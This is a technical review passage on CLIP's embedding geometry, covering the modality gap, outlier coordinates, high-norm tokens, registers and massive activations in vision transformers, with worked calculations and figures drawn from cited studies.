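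They support this with a measure called conformity, the average cosine between one embedding and all the others. High-conformity images showed scenes that could be anywhere, while low-conformity images showed distinctive people or objects. Among captions, "A picture of some food on a plate" had high conformity, and one about a calico cat drinking from a tap had low conformity. Conformity correlated at 0.9998 with the cosine to the average embedding, but this is nearly guaranteed by algebra, since the average of many dot products is the dot product with the average. Conformity measures similarity within CLIP's own space, so it cannot independently show that common scenes lie near the average. A stricter test would count how often each kind of scene occurs in CLIP's training data.

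Levi and Gilboa also moved the image cloud towards and away from the origin, treating the 5,000 pairs as one batch. The loss was lowest near the cloud's trained position. Moving the cloud to the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP already matched correctly but raised it by more for the others. The offset therefore suits the rest of this trained model, though a model trained without an offset might have adapted to its absence.

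### Comparing a value with its average

With such an offset, the size of a number in one embedding reveals little about the image. The informative quantity is its distance from the average for that coordinate, in units of the standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

Suppose an image has a value of −0.60 at one coordinate, where the mean over images is −0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Its $z$ is −1, which is ordinary. The same image has a value of 0.09 at another coordinate, where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is also 0.02, so its $z$ there is 4.5. If the values were normally distributed, fewer than one image in 100,000 would be that far from the mean in either direction. Sorting the embedding by absolute value would rank −0.60 above 0.09, even though only 0.09 is unusual compared with other images.

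| | Value | Average over images | Standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but ordinary | −0.60 | −0.58 | 0.02 | −1 |
| Small but unusual | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

The frame that disrupted the robot's choices belongs in the lower row of this table. Its values in dimensions 316 and 440 were extreme for an image, but every ordinary image has larger values in dimensions 413 and 644. A cut-off on raw size, applied to the image alone, would therefore remove 413 and 644 and could easily leave the anomalous values in place.

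The average has to come from a suitable collection of images embedded by the same model. Including texts would give an average that describes neither group. The choice of images matters because an ordinary street scene may look extreme at many coordinates when compared with an average over photographs of dogs. For long-tailed distributions such as those at 316 and 440, using a percentile is safer than assuming a normal distribution, because values 4 or 5 standard deviations from the mean occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. A high $z$ on one image only identifies a coordinate to investigate, by collecting other images with high values and checking them against the requirements for matching a concept.

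Dividing an embedding by its length can make a constant coordinate vary between images. For example, if a coordinate is exactly −6 for every image before division, its normalised value is −0.58 when the other coordinates together have a length of 8.43, and −0.60 when they have a length of 8. Some of the variation in a large normalised coordinate may therefore come from the rest of the vector, which one can check by looking at the embedding before division.

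### How far the large coordinates vary

Schrodi and colleagues compared the average image and text embeddings in CLIP ViT-B/16 and in SigLIP, a related Google model with a different contrastive loss. They plotted the embeddings on two coordinates, the one with the largest average for images and the one with the largest average for texts. These two coordinates separated images from texts perfectly. Each varied widely within one group and hardly at all within the other.

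These coordinates are therefore not strictly constant, whereas An and colleagues stress how little the peaks they measured vary. The two findings come from different models and may also reflect different standards of comparison. A standard deviation of 0.05 is small compared with a peak of 0.5 but large compared with the other coordinates, whose typical size is about 0.04.

A coordinate that varies across images may carry information about them, but if it is nearly constant across texts, it can do little to distinguish captions. If a coordinate stood for dogs, the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car" would need different values there.

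Such a coordinate could still carry information about confidence, which falls as the coordinate grows. Schrodi and colleagues propose that the gap helps CLIP express uncertainty. The temperature changes the confidence of all predictions at once, whereas a change in the embedding can do so for one image. To test their proposal, they fine-tuned a model on captions with three quarters of the text removed. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when it could change, and the predictions ended up about equally uncertain. This fits Levi and Gilboa's account of common scenes. On either account, a large coordinate would reflect something about how many captions fit an image, not an object in it.

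### Setting the large coordinates to zero

Schrodi and colleagues also removed coordinates one at a time from both image and text embeddings, starting with those whose image and text averages differed most, and renormalized the embeddings after each removal. The gap closed gradually. Performance on MS-COCO fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as they removed more coordinates, but never returned to its original level. ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

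Their appendix gives a four-coordinate example of how removing a coordinate can change which of two texts best matches an image. The image and both texts have a large value at the first coordinate.

| | Embedding before division by length | Cosine with the image | After removing the first coordinate | After removing the second as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 | | | |
| Right text | 5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.822 | 0.993 |
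| Wrong text | 5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45 | 0.975 | 0.917 | 0.986 |

The right text is the better match at first, the worse match after one removal, and the better match again after two. Schrodi and colleagues note the second reversal but don't give the figures in the last column, which can be calculated from the same vectors. The first coordinate is 5 in both texts, so its value alone can't identify the right one. It affects the result through its contribution to each vector's length. The wrong text has larger values in its other coordinates, so it points further away from the first axis, and the image lies almost entirely along that axis. The example is exaggerated, because the first coordinate accounts for over 98% of the image's squared length, while the peak in Long-CLIP accounts for about 25%.

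A fall in accuracy after removing a large coordinate is therefore weak evidence that the coordinate stood for anything. Schrodi and colleagues measured overall performance, which can't show whether the damage was selective, as we would expect if the coordinate stood for a concept.

An and colleagues tried a milder intervention, limiting every value to the range from −0.1 to 0.1 and then dividing by length again. The gap remained severe by their classification, partly because clipping leaves some of the offset in place. A peak of −1/2 in every image becomes −0.1, which still differs from the texts in the same direction. The other coordinates also contribute to the gap. If texts average about zero at coordinate 93 and images average about zero at 134 and 313, the three peaks account for about 0.47 of the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.98 in Long-CLIP. Roughly half the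 squared distance would then lie outside the peaks.

### Subtracting the average instead

The method that An and colleagues recommend is to subtract the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text, and then divide by length again. This removes the offset at all coordinates and keeps each embedding's deviation from it. With $m$ for the average image and $n$ for the average text, the dot product before the new division is

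$$(x-m)\cdot(y-n) = x\cdot y - x\cdot n - m\cdot y + m\cdot n$$

When CLIP ranks images for one caption, the last two terms are the same for every image, so the only correction is $-x\cdot n$, which penalises each image for resembling the average text. The robot's bad frame resembled the average text in this way because dimensions 316 and 440 dominate the average text in that model. When CLIP ranks captions for one image, the only correction is $-m\cdot y$, which penalises captions that resemble the average image.

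The subtraction reduced the distance between the centres to about 0.01. Its effect on accuracy is less clear. An and colleagues report that accuracy in finding the right image for a caption rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, but 7.5 of those 9.2 percentage points came from fine-tuning the model before subtracting the averages. They also tested subtraction on a ResNet-50 CLIP without fine-tuning, which better isolates its effect. In the table, retrieval is the percentage of queries for which the correct item ranked first among 1,000 in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes.

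| Model | Distance between centres | Caption for an image | Image for a caption | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original | 0.76 | 69.6% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 73.7% | 74.6% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned, averages subtracted | 0.01 | 73.3% | 76.3% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-50, original | 0.76 | 71.3% | 67.2% | not given |
| ResNet-50, averages subtracted | 0.01 | 68.0% | 70.3% | not given |

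In both models, finding images for a caption improved and finding captions for an image got worse. The gain in image search would be expected if some images score too highly with every caption. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.3% for the original ViT-B/32 to 54.3% for the fine-tuned model with averages subtracted. An and colleagues give no ImageNet figure for the fine-tuned model alone, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from the subtraction.

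These tests used averages of the test images and captions themselves. Averaging as few as 32 samples reduced the distance between the centres to 0.19, though retrieval was a few points lower than with the full set. For a single new image, the averages would have to come from another collection, and the result would depend on how similar that collection was.

### Whether closing the gap harms accuracy

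Another way to close the gap, used by Liang and colleagues, is to shift the image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between their centres. An and colleagues applied this to the ResNet-50 model and brought the centres to within 0.02, nearly as close as subtraction did. Retrieval accuracy fell to 47.0% for captions and 51.2% for images. The two methods leave almost the same gap but differ in accuracy by about 20 points, so the size of the gap can't determine accuracy.

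Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain why sliding does harm. Write $g = m - n$ for the vector between the centres and $\alpha$ for the strength of the correction. The method replaces $x$ by $x-\alpha g$ and $y$ by $y+\alpha g$. For a given image, the score of class *c*, whose sentence embedding is $t_c$, then changes by $-\alpha\, g\cdot t_c$ plus terms that are the same for all classes. The class-dependent part is

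$$-\alpha\, g\cdot t_c = -\alpha\, m\cdot t_c + \alpha\, n\cdot t_c$$

Subtracting the averages produces only a term like the first one on the right. Sliding also adds the second term, which raises the scores of classes whose sentences resemble the average sentence, so those classes are predicted for images of all kinds.

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten image collections with ViT-B/32. As they increased $\alpha$, the gap shrank steadily, while average accuracy rose a little and then fell. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the bias that the formula assigns to a class had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images that CLIP put in that class, and a correlation of 0.78 with the number of previously correct predictions that changed to that class. Methods that close the gap by training the encoders kept accuracy level or raised it. Where accuracy did fall under such training, predictions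 tended to concentrate on fewer classes, but Sato and colleagues treat this only as a correlation.

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the gap hardly matters for retrieval within a trained model. Retrieval requires only that the right caption score higher than the wrong ones, and a constant offset doesn't change that order. Clustering depends on distances, so images and captions of cats form a looser group if a gap separates the images from the captions. When they added loss terms that close the gap, clustering improved by several points on their measure and retrieval stayed about the same or rose slightly. Their argument assumes that the gap is at right angles to every direction that varies with content. That can be only approximately true of OpenAI's models, because subtracting the averages changed the ResNet-50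 retrieval figures by about 3 points.

Comparisons between models don't establish whether a larger gap helps or hurts performance. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found a weak tendency for models with a larger gap to perform better, but model size and embedding size were more strongly related to performance. Within groups of models that shared training data, the tendency reversed in 7 of 10 comparisons, mostly without statistical significance. The 12 models trained on OpenAI's data showed no clear relation between gap and performance.

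These experiments favour interpreting a large coordinate's average separately from its deviations. Removing the whole average offset leaves most of CLIP's retrieval ability intact, which would be surprising if the large constant values stood for visual content.

### Outlier dimensions in language models

Researchers had already found the same pattern in language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn each word into a vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called the responsible dimensions "rogue". According to *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), they used the average cosine between embeddings to show that these models' vectors lie in a narrow cone. The 2024 paper removed components of a large CLIP model that made a detector of generated images less reliable on unfamiliar data. Without them, the CLIP embeddings spread more evenly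 across directions.

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traces the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to layer normalisation and to the vectors that encode a word's position in the text. These outliers were large for nearly all inputs and did not represent the meaning of the words. Clipping them made the embedding space more uniform and improved results for sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors.

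Outlier dimensions can be necessary to the network even if they carry no meaning. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two outlier dimensions in the standard BERT model, 308 and 381, by their unusually large weights in layer normalisation. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions of layer normalisation led to wrong and often nonsensical predictions, while disabling two random dimensions made almost no difference. The clipping experiment changed only the finished vectors and left the network's computation intact, whereas disabling a dimension inside the network disturbs every later layer that relies on it.

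Like the finished vectors, CLIP's final embedding is not processed by any later layer. It is only divided by its length and compared with other embeddings, so the effect of removing a coordinate can be calculated exactly. The language-model results are a better guide to the effects of changing the encoder's tokens.

### Why there is an offset and why it lies on a few axes

An account of why images and texts have different averages need not explain why a handful of coordinates carry most of the difference.

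Liang and colleagues hold that training preserves a separation between image and text embeddings that is already present at initialisation, whereas Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to the shortage of information in captions. An image encoder has no information about which details a caption will include, so it can't match the caption's embedding closely. The loss can still fall if mismatched images and texts move apart. Because the loss pushes images away only from texts, never from other images, the two groups separate.

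Their evidence comes from a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits with five further attributes, such as colour and thickness. The researchers kept the images the same and varied how many attributes each caption mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more attributes. When they mentioned all of them, training closed even a gap that was large at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training merely preserves the gap. In another experiment, on 12 million real image-text pairs, removing half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap. These results are good evidence that missing information can produce a gap, but the small models trained on synthetic data don't establish how much of the gap in OpenAI's CLIP it explains.

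Layer normalisation can easily produce an offset. Before the final projection, it adds a learned constant to each channel of the class token, and the projection turns these constants into one fixed vector that is added to every image's embedding. Training can make this vector as long as needed to reduce the loss. None of the CLIP studies here measures how much of the offset comes from this vector.

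None of this favors any particular axis, because rotating both encoders' outputs together changes how the offset is spread over the coordinates but not the loss. If the offset pointed in a random direction, a gap of 0.99 would mean a difference of about 0.044 in a typical coordinate and usually around 0.14 in the largest. The value of −1/2 in Long-CLIP is much larger in magnitude, so something must have aligned the offset with the axes.

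Schrodi and colleagues conjecture that using a few dimensions is the most efficient way to separate images from texts while still matching pairs well. They did not test this, and it would explain why the model uses few directions but not why those directions are coordinate axes. The Adam optimiser remains the obvious candidate for explaining the alignment with the axes, because its updates depend on them. Repeating the synthetic experiment with plain gradient descent could test this. If Adam is responsible, the gap should still appear when captions lack information, but a few coordinates should no longer account for most of it.

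## Very large activations inside the image encoder

Some tokens inside CLIP's vision transformers also have a few channels with far larger values than the rest. These values appear at only a few patches of each image, and the patches differ between images, whereas a large coordinate of the final embedding tends to be large for nearly every image. Researchers disagree about whether the tokens at these patches hold no information, hold information about the whole image, or supply a constant that attention relies on.

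### The same pattern on background patches

Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, passed 500 MS-COCO photographs through a CLIP ViT-B/16 and computed the kurtosis of each of the 196 patch tokens' 768-channel vectors at every layer. From a middle layer onwards, the vectors fell into two groups, one with ordinary kurtosis and one with very high kurtosis. The high kurtosis stayed at the same patches through the later layers.

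The sparsest vector from each image had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from other images, so the same channels were large in almost the same proportions whatever the photograph showed. Such repetition does not depend on CLIP's training. A ViT trained on ImageNet labels had its own repeated pattern, with an average correlation of 0.927, and so did a compact transformer (0.979). In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the pattern was mostly a single channel.

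Large channels dominate a correlation, so a value of 0.996 gives little information about the small ones. If each vector is a shared pattern plus a remainder that is unrelated from image to image, a correlation of 0.996 means that the shared pattern accounts for 99.6% of the variance across channels. The remaining 0.4% could still hold information about the photograph.

The pattern was also close to the first principal component of the patch tokens, the direction along which they vary most. A few extreme tokens are enough to cause this. If 2% of tokens have a value of 100 along some direction and the others are near zero, the variance along it is about 196, compared with 1 along a direction where all tokens vary by about one unit. Any measure of similarity between layers or models that uses raw patch tokens will therefore depend heavily on this pattern.

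Robinson and colleagues call the pattern a "null code" and interpret it as marking regions that don't help to identify the main object. Their reasons are that the patches lie in backgrounds and uniform textures, and that the pattern is the same whatever the image contains. They judged the patches' locations by eye. They did not test what information the tokens held, or remove the pattern to see what changed.

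### How a large channel suppresses the others

Robinson and colleagues propose that the pattern works through layer normalisation, which comes before every attention step and every MLP step. For a token $h$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over its channels, the normalised value of channel *c* is

$$\bar h_c = \frac{h_c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

One huge channel inflates $\sigma$, and dividing by $\sigma$ then shrinks the differences between all the other channels. A token with four channels is enough to see this:

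| Token | Mean | Standard deviation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.22 | 0, 1.63, −0.82, −0.82 |
| 40, 2, −1, −1 | 10 | 17.4 | 1.73, −0.46, −0.63, −0.63 |
| 80, 2, −1, −1 | 20 | 34.7 | 1.73, −0.52, −0.61, −0.61 |

The second and third channels are 3 apart in every row. After normalisation they are 2.45 apart in the first row, 0.17 in the second and 0.09 in the third. If the 2 meant that the patch contained fur, that information would have little effect on the next step once the first channel had reached 40. Raising that channel from 40 to 80 hardly changes the result, so its exact size matters little.

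With four channels, the large one also shifts the mean and pushes the others to about −0.6 after normalisation. With 768 channels, this shift almost disappears. A single dominant channel approaches 27.7, and the other 767 approach −0.04.

Layer normalisation then applies learned factors and constants, but these are the same for every token, so they can't restore the lost contrast in one token without exaggerating it in the others. The suppression affects only the input to the attention and MLP steps, because each step adds its output to the original, unnormalised token. The 2 is still in that token, and a later layer could use it if a layer in between cancelled the 40.

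Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with one image at layer 9. One channel had high values on both the salient parts of the picture and the patches with the null code, but after normalisation only the salient parts stood out. They expect the pattern to have other effects besides this masking, because many of the weights that compute attention also respond to it, some positively and some negatively.

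### High-norm tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found what appears to be the same phenomenon by measuring each token's norm (its length). They worked mainly with DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without captions. In its 40-layer version, most patch tokens had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens began to differ from the others around layer 15, and they appeared only after the first third of training. They were mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

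Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models to make various predictions from a single token. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for pixel reconstruction, where it gives the error.

| Prediction | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | not given |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | not given |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
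| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

High-norm tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, but much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store global information. They added extra tokens, called registers, to store it instead. Registers start with learned values, and the model discards them at the end. Models trained with registers had no patch tokens with unusually high norms. These included an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP), whose zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 60.1% with registers and 59.9% without.

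Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but smaller CLIP models can have them too. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found at least as many such tokens in the base-size OpenCLIP as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. They also warn against identifying these tokens from attention maps alone, because some patches in DINOv2-L received a lot of attention but didn't have a high norm.

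CLIP ViT-L/14 has only about two or three such tokens among the 256 patches of an image, according to Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*. Backgrounds usually cover far more than three patches, so the large channels are absent from most background patches and can't serve as a detector of "background". (ConvNeXt may be different, since Robinson and colleagues saw the pattern at seemingly all background locations there.)

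### Massive activations as constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied individual values instead of whole tokens. They call a value a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. This differs from an outlier channel, which is large at most tokens. They found 10 and 25 outlier channels in two LLaMA2 language models, and none of these channels had massive activations.

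Sun and colleagues found fewer than four massive activations per image in CLIP's ViT-L, always in the same channels but at different patches. The values first appeared at layer 13 of 24 and changed little from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero at that layer significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their average values hardly changed it. These values therefore act like constants, because the encoder depends on them being large but makes little use of how they vary.

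Their explanation involves attention. Each attention head computes three vectors from every normalised token, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the second token gets, and the head adds up the value vectors with these weights. Write $p_i$ for the weight that a given token places on token *i*, $v_i$ for the value vector of token *i*, and $C$ for the tokens with massive activations. The head's output is

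$$\sum_{i\in C} p_i v_i + \sum_{i\notin C} p_i v_i$$

Normalisation makes the tokens in $C$ nearly the same in every input, so their keys and values are nearly constant. These tokens also receive most of the attention. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was almost identical across tokens and sentences, so it acted as a fixed vector added to the output.

Because the attention weights must add up to 1, these tokens also limit how much the other tokens contribute to a head's output. If these tokens receive 70% of the attention, the others share 30%, and removing them would increase every other contribution by a factor of 3.3. This would explain why removing a constant can do so much damage. Deleting one coordinate of the final embedding similarly affects the rest, because the embedding is divided by its length.

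Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by training small GPT-2 language models in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the input. The massive activations disappeared and performance was unchanged. They also replaced every register in DINOv2 models with its average over 10,000 images, at every layer. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of the four models, although the replacement removed any information about the individual image from the registers.

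### The neurons that produce high-norm tokens

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to individual neurons. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the high norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than 10 of that layer's 3,072 neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches, and similar neurons in earlier layers were active at the same places. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. Unlike randomly chosen neurons, the register neurons they examined in layer 5 had unusually large output weights to a few channels, including 408 and 579. Robinson and colleagues had also found a few MLP output vectors in CLIP that closely matched the null code.

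To test whether these neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when they were given the register neurons' activations. The position of the high norm therefore depends on these particular neurons and their output weights. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small cause in language models, where the value of one input channel to a feed-forward layer determines whether massive activations appear.

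Jiang and colleagues also moved the high norm from the image tokens to an extra token that starts as all zeros. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. Setting the register neurons to zero without adding this token reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they kept the neurons at zero but gave each attention head a fixed key and value, taken from the extra token and averaged over 1,000 images.

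| Model and measure | Unchanged | Large activations removed | Constant in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, average over five language tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot ImageNet | 71.3% | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L with registers, ImageNet | 86.3% | not tested | 86.2% |

In the LLaMA2 row, from Sun and colleagues, the intervention changed as few as four numbers. The DINOv2 row replaced whole registers.

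Jiang and colleagues argue that the role of register neurons doesn't depend on the image, and that correlating their activity with image features therefore can't reveal it. A search for images that strongly activate one of these neurons would probably turn up skies, walls and other plain areas, and might lead to the label "background", which the interventions show to be misleading.

### No information, global information or a constant

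The best evidence that a high norm hides a patch's content comes from photographs with misleading words written on them, which often make CLIP name the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms in OpenAI's CLIP onto the patches with text. CLIP then chose the misleading word in 7.5% of about 1,000 images, down from 50.5%. Painting over the text instead reduced the rate to 7.6%. This fits the layer-normalisation mechanism well, since the text was still in the pixels but later layers made little use of it. It also supports the part of the null-code account that concerns the patch's own content. Darcet and colleagues' tests of position and pixels also suggest that high-norm patches lose information about their own content, although the loss is partial.

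The same tokens do hold information about the whole image, at least in DINOv2. In Darcet and colleagues' table, classifying ImageNet images from these tokens is only about 3 points more accurate than from ordinary ones, but Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, with 84.5% for a high-norm token and 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. The near-constant pattern in CLIP does not rule out that its tokens hold such information too, because a linear classifier can amplify small differences between vectors that are 99.6% alike.

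However, the encoder may not use this information. In Lu and colleagues' example from CLIP ViT-L/14, the tokens whose activations were becoming massive attended strongly to the class token, so the information could be a by-product of copying that token's content.

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides another link between high-norm tokens and global information in CLIP. The researchers cropped each of 1,000 images twice, shifting the second crop by one patch horizontally and vertically, so that most patches had the same pixels in both. The high norms often moved to different patches. In ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to high-norm tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. So a patch's content can't be the only thing that determines whether its norm is high.

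However, this doesn't require the tokens to store global information. Lu and colleagues found that when they masked a massive token in CLIP ViT-L/14, another patch became massive in its place, and the substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order. If many plain patches could become massive but only two or three do, a small shift of the crop could change which ones.

The experiments with constants are the strongest evidence about what the encoder needs. Sun and colleagues fixed only two values in CLIP and left the rest of the token unchanged, so their test couldn't rule out that the encoder uses global information in the other channels. Jiang and colleagues used keys and values that were the same for every image, and this restored zero-shot accuracy completely. A constant is therefore enough for ImageNet classification, though other tasks might still use other information in these tokens.

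In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) suggest that high-norm tokens carry texture and background structure. They studied the top 2.37% of tokens by norm in DINOv2-small, one of the sizes in which Darcet and colleagues saw no high-norm outliers, so their tokens may be ordinary ones from the upper end of the range. Removing features of these tokens also changed the model's representation by only 0.31%, unlike the large losses in CLIP.

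### The link to the outlier coordinates of the embedding

None of these experiments shows that the large channels cause the outlier coordinates of the final embedding, such as coordinate 93 in ViT-B/32. The embedding comes from the class token alone. Robinson and colleagues left that token out of their analysis, and the large channels that they and Sun and colleagues describe in CLIP are on patch tokens.

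A patch token can affect the class token only through attention, by way of its value vector. Some evidence suggests that little of the pattern reaches the class token. Robinson and colleagues found that CLIP's query and key weights matched the null code more closely than its value weights did. Darcet and colleagues saw the high-norm patches clearly in maps of OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in maps of its values, as if the value weights sent the large channels to zero. They judged this by eye and did not measure it.

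A high-norm token can still add nearly the same vector to the class token in every image, if its value vector and its share of the attention barely change between images. This addition would become part of the offset that all image embeddings share. Lu and colleagues found that high-norm tokens in the later layers slightly hinder the class token from collecting information, and that masking them there gave modest gains on several tasks. This confirms that high-norm tokens affect the class token, but doesn't show that they affect any particular coordinate.

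The class token could also have large channels of its own. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations on the class token of a small vision transformer that is not a CLIP model. If CLIP's class token has them too, their effect on the embedding depends on the last two steps of the encoder. Before division by length, coordinate *j* of ViT-B/16 is

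$$y_j = \sum_{c=1}^{768} W_{cj}\,(g_c\,\bar h_c + b_c)$$

where $\bar h$ is the normalised class token, $g$ and $b$ are the learned factors and constants of the last layer normalisation, and $W$ is the projection matrix. Suppose that one channel contributes $g_c\bar h_c = 20$. If its 512 weights in $W$ are all plus or minus 0.05, it moves every coordinate by 1 and creates no outlier. If one of those weights is 0.5, it moves that coordinate by 10. One has to look at the trained weights to know which case applies.

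Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show whether the high-norm tokens cause the outlier coordinates. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norm to an extra token, the class token could still receive the same constant from that token, so any outlier coordinate that depended on the constant would have survived. A direct test would measure each embedding coordinate's average with the encoder intact, with the register neurons at zero, and with the fixed keys and values added. If the outlier coordinates shrank in the second condition and returned in the third, the high-norm tokens would be at least part of the cause. They can't be the whole cause, because CLIP's text embeddings also have outlier coordinates and the text encoder receives no image patches.

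## Probes with labelled images

One can test what a number in the embedding responds to by sorting labelled images by that number and checking whether the images with a certain label come first. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on CLIP in *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts*, but they used directions taken from its classifier rather than single coordinates.

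*Interpreting CLIP*, the version that Crabbé and colleagues published in 2024, covers 39 models with five architectures. Sixteen are CLIP encoders used zero-shot, and sixteen are the same encoders after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Four models learned from ImageNet labels alone. The other three are ResNet-50 models trained with CLIP's method on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet images with captions.

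### Kurtosis and robustness

The study's aim was to explain why CLIP copes so well with altered versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-Sketch. Across many ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet ($a$) predicts average accuracy on five altered versions ($s$):

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.76\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a} - 1.49$$

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's actual accuracy on the altered versions exceeds this prediction. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classifies 68% of ImageNet images correctly, so its predicted accuracy on the altered versions is 29%. Its actual accuracy on them averages 60%, so its effective robustness is 31 percentage points.

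The table compares effective robustness with kurtosis within each embedding, averaged over the ImageNet test images.

| Encoder and training data | Kurtosis, zero-shot | Robustness, zero-shot | Kurtosis, fine-tuned | Robustness, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 73.6 | 21 | 4.6 | 8 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 8.0 | 7 | 3.9 | 1 |
| ResNet-101, OpenAI | 32.1 | 24 | 3.4 | 11 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 81.0 | 31 | 3.4 | 14 |
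| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 10.9 | 24 | 3.4 | 13 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 25.2 | 26 | 3.7 | 12 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 74.6 | 24 | 3.1 | 10 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 12.1 | 27 | 3.2 | 12 |

The models trained only on ImageNet labels had no outliers, with a kurtosis between 2.9 and 4.2. The ImageNet-Captions models also had no outliers, and almost no effective robustness. CoCa, another family of image-text models, resembled CLIP. Its two sizes had a kurtosis of 12.0 and 15.5, which fell to 3.6 and 4.6 after fine-tuning.

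These comparisons help narrow down the cause of outlier coordinates. CLIP's ResNets have them, so the massive activations on a vision transformer's patch tokens aren't needed to produce them. Crabbé and colleagues also trained ResNets with CLIP's modified architecture on ImageNet labels, using AdamW, a variant of Adam. These models had a kurtosis of 2.9, so neither that architecture nor an Adam-type optimiser is enough to produce outliers. Results from the ImageNet-Captions models suggest that a contrastive loss on images and texts isn't enough either. Those models differ from OpenAI's in the size and variety of their training data, and their ImageNet accuracy is only 25% to 28%, so it is unclear what they lack that would produce outliers.

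Crabbé and colleagues found outliers only in robust models and conclude that outliers indicate robustness. But kurtosis is a poor measure of how robust a model is. Among the ViT-B/32 models in the table, the one with the lower kurtosis is slightly more robust. Outliers aren't necessary for robustness either, since the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from OpenAI keeps 14 points of effective robustness with a kurtosis of 3.4. Averaging the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version in different proportions made kurtosis and robustness fall together in the OpenAI and LAION models. Fine-tuning also changes many other things, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

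These averages also don't distinguish a coordinate that is constant across images from one that detects a concept. In a vector of 512 numbers, one coordinate with 38% of the squared length produces a kurtosis of about 74.6 if the other values are Gaussian. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, that coordinate could have the same value for every image. It would then contribute 0.38 to the average cosine similarity between images, which is about 0.47. A constant value is the more likely explanation in this model, given the offset that Levi and Gilboa measured.

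### The direction with the most weight in the classifier

A large coordinate might have no effect on classification, so Crabbé and colleagues looked for directions that matter to both the classifier and the image encoder. They applied singular value decomposition to the zero-shot classifier $W$, the matrix whose rows are the sentence embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

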